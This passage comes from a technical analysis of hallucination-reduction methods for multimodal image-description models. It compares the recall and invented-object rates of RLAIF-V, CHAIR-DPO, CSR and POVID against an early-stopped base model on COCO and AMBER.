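The repair recovers nearly all the lost recall but loses most of the improvement in accuracy. More than half of the appended objects aren't in the picture, because the program never checks them against it. In one picture of a truck, the base model also named, with fair confidence, cars and a fire hydrant that weren't there, and the program added all three to RLAIF-V's description. Choosing objects at random instead of by probability gave error rates 1.6 to 3.8 points higher at about the same recall.

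Beating the unmodified base model is a weak test, because the repaired descriptions have slightly lower recall and the base model could lower its own error rate by stopping a little sooner. Compared with the base model stopped early, only the repaired RLAIF-V was clearly better. A threshold set to restore only about half the lost recall gave better results. With that threshold, CHAIR-DPO reached 70.6% recall, and 12.0% of the kinds of object it named were invented, compared with 16.4% for the base model stopped at the same recall. RLAIF-V had a similar advantage, while CSR's was too small to be sure of.

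### What the trade is worth

Lee studied only models whose training had lowered recall, which excluded POVID's public version because its recall was slightly above the base model's. That version barely reduced the share of object mentions that were invented, from 14.4% in the base model to 13.7%. The share of descriptions with at least one invented object rose from 47.2% to 58.0%, whereas the original study had reported a large drop.

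Other methods may have reduced errors without lowering coverage. HALVA and mDPO, as described earlier, reduced LLaVA-1.5's errors on AMBER while slightly raising its coverage. Compagnoni and colleagues' table that includes REVERSE also lists MFPO, a related method with an image term. MFPO's coverage is 55.7%, four points above the base model's, and 22.5% of its descriptions contain errors. If these results hold up in a common test, early stopping can't explain them, because it can only lower coverage. SARGO, whose reward includes coverage, may also avoid the loss. Lee didn't test any of these four methods.

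The results also come from one base model, one prompt asking for detailed descriptions, and greedy decoding. Both of Lee's main image sets are from COCO. On AMBER, which has a longer list of objects, RLAIF-V lost much less coverage and kept most of its gain, so the stopping share depends a good deal on the images and on which objects the test counts.

A model that names fewer objects can still be the better choice. On Lee's first COCO set, the base model named about 2.4 real and 0.8 invented kinds of object per description, and RLAIF-V named about 2.0 and 0.2. RLAIF-V dropped nearly two invented objects for every real one it lost. This is an improvement for a reader who minds a false object at least half as much as a missing one, whether it comes from better use of the picture or from caution. F1, which weighs the two kinds of error differently, rose by only 1.8 points, and the 95% interval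 just includes zero.

An index for searching a photo library might need every object, while an automatic caption on a news photograph might be better without the doubtful ones. Some methods let the user choose the balance. *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucinations via Gradient-based Self-Reflection* (2025) treats early stopping as an adjustable setting and reports recall and length alongside CHAIR scores. *Controlling Multimodal LLMs via Reward-guided Decoding* (2025) scores possible continuations with two reward functions, one for avoiding hallucination and one for naming more of the real objects, and the user sets their relative weight each time the model runs.
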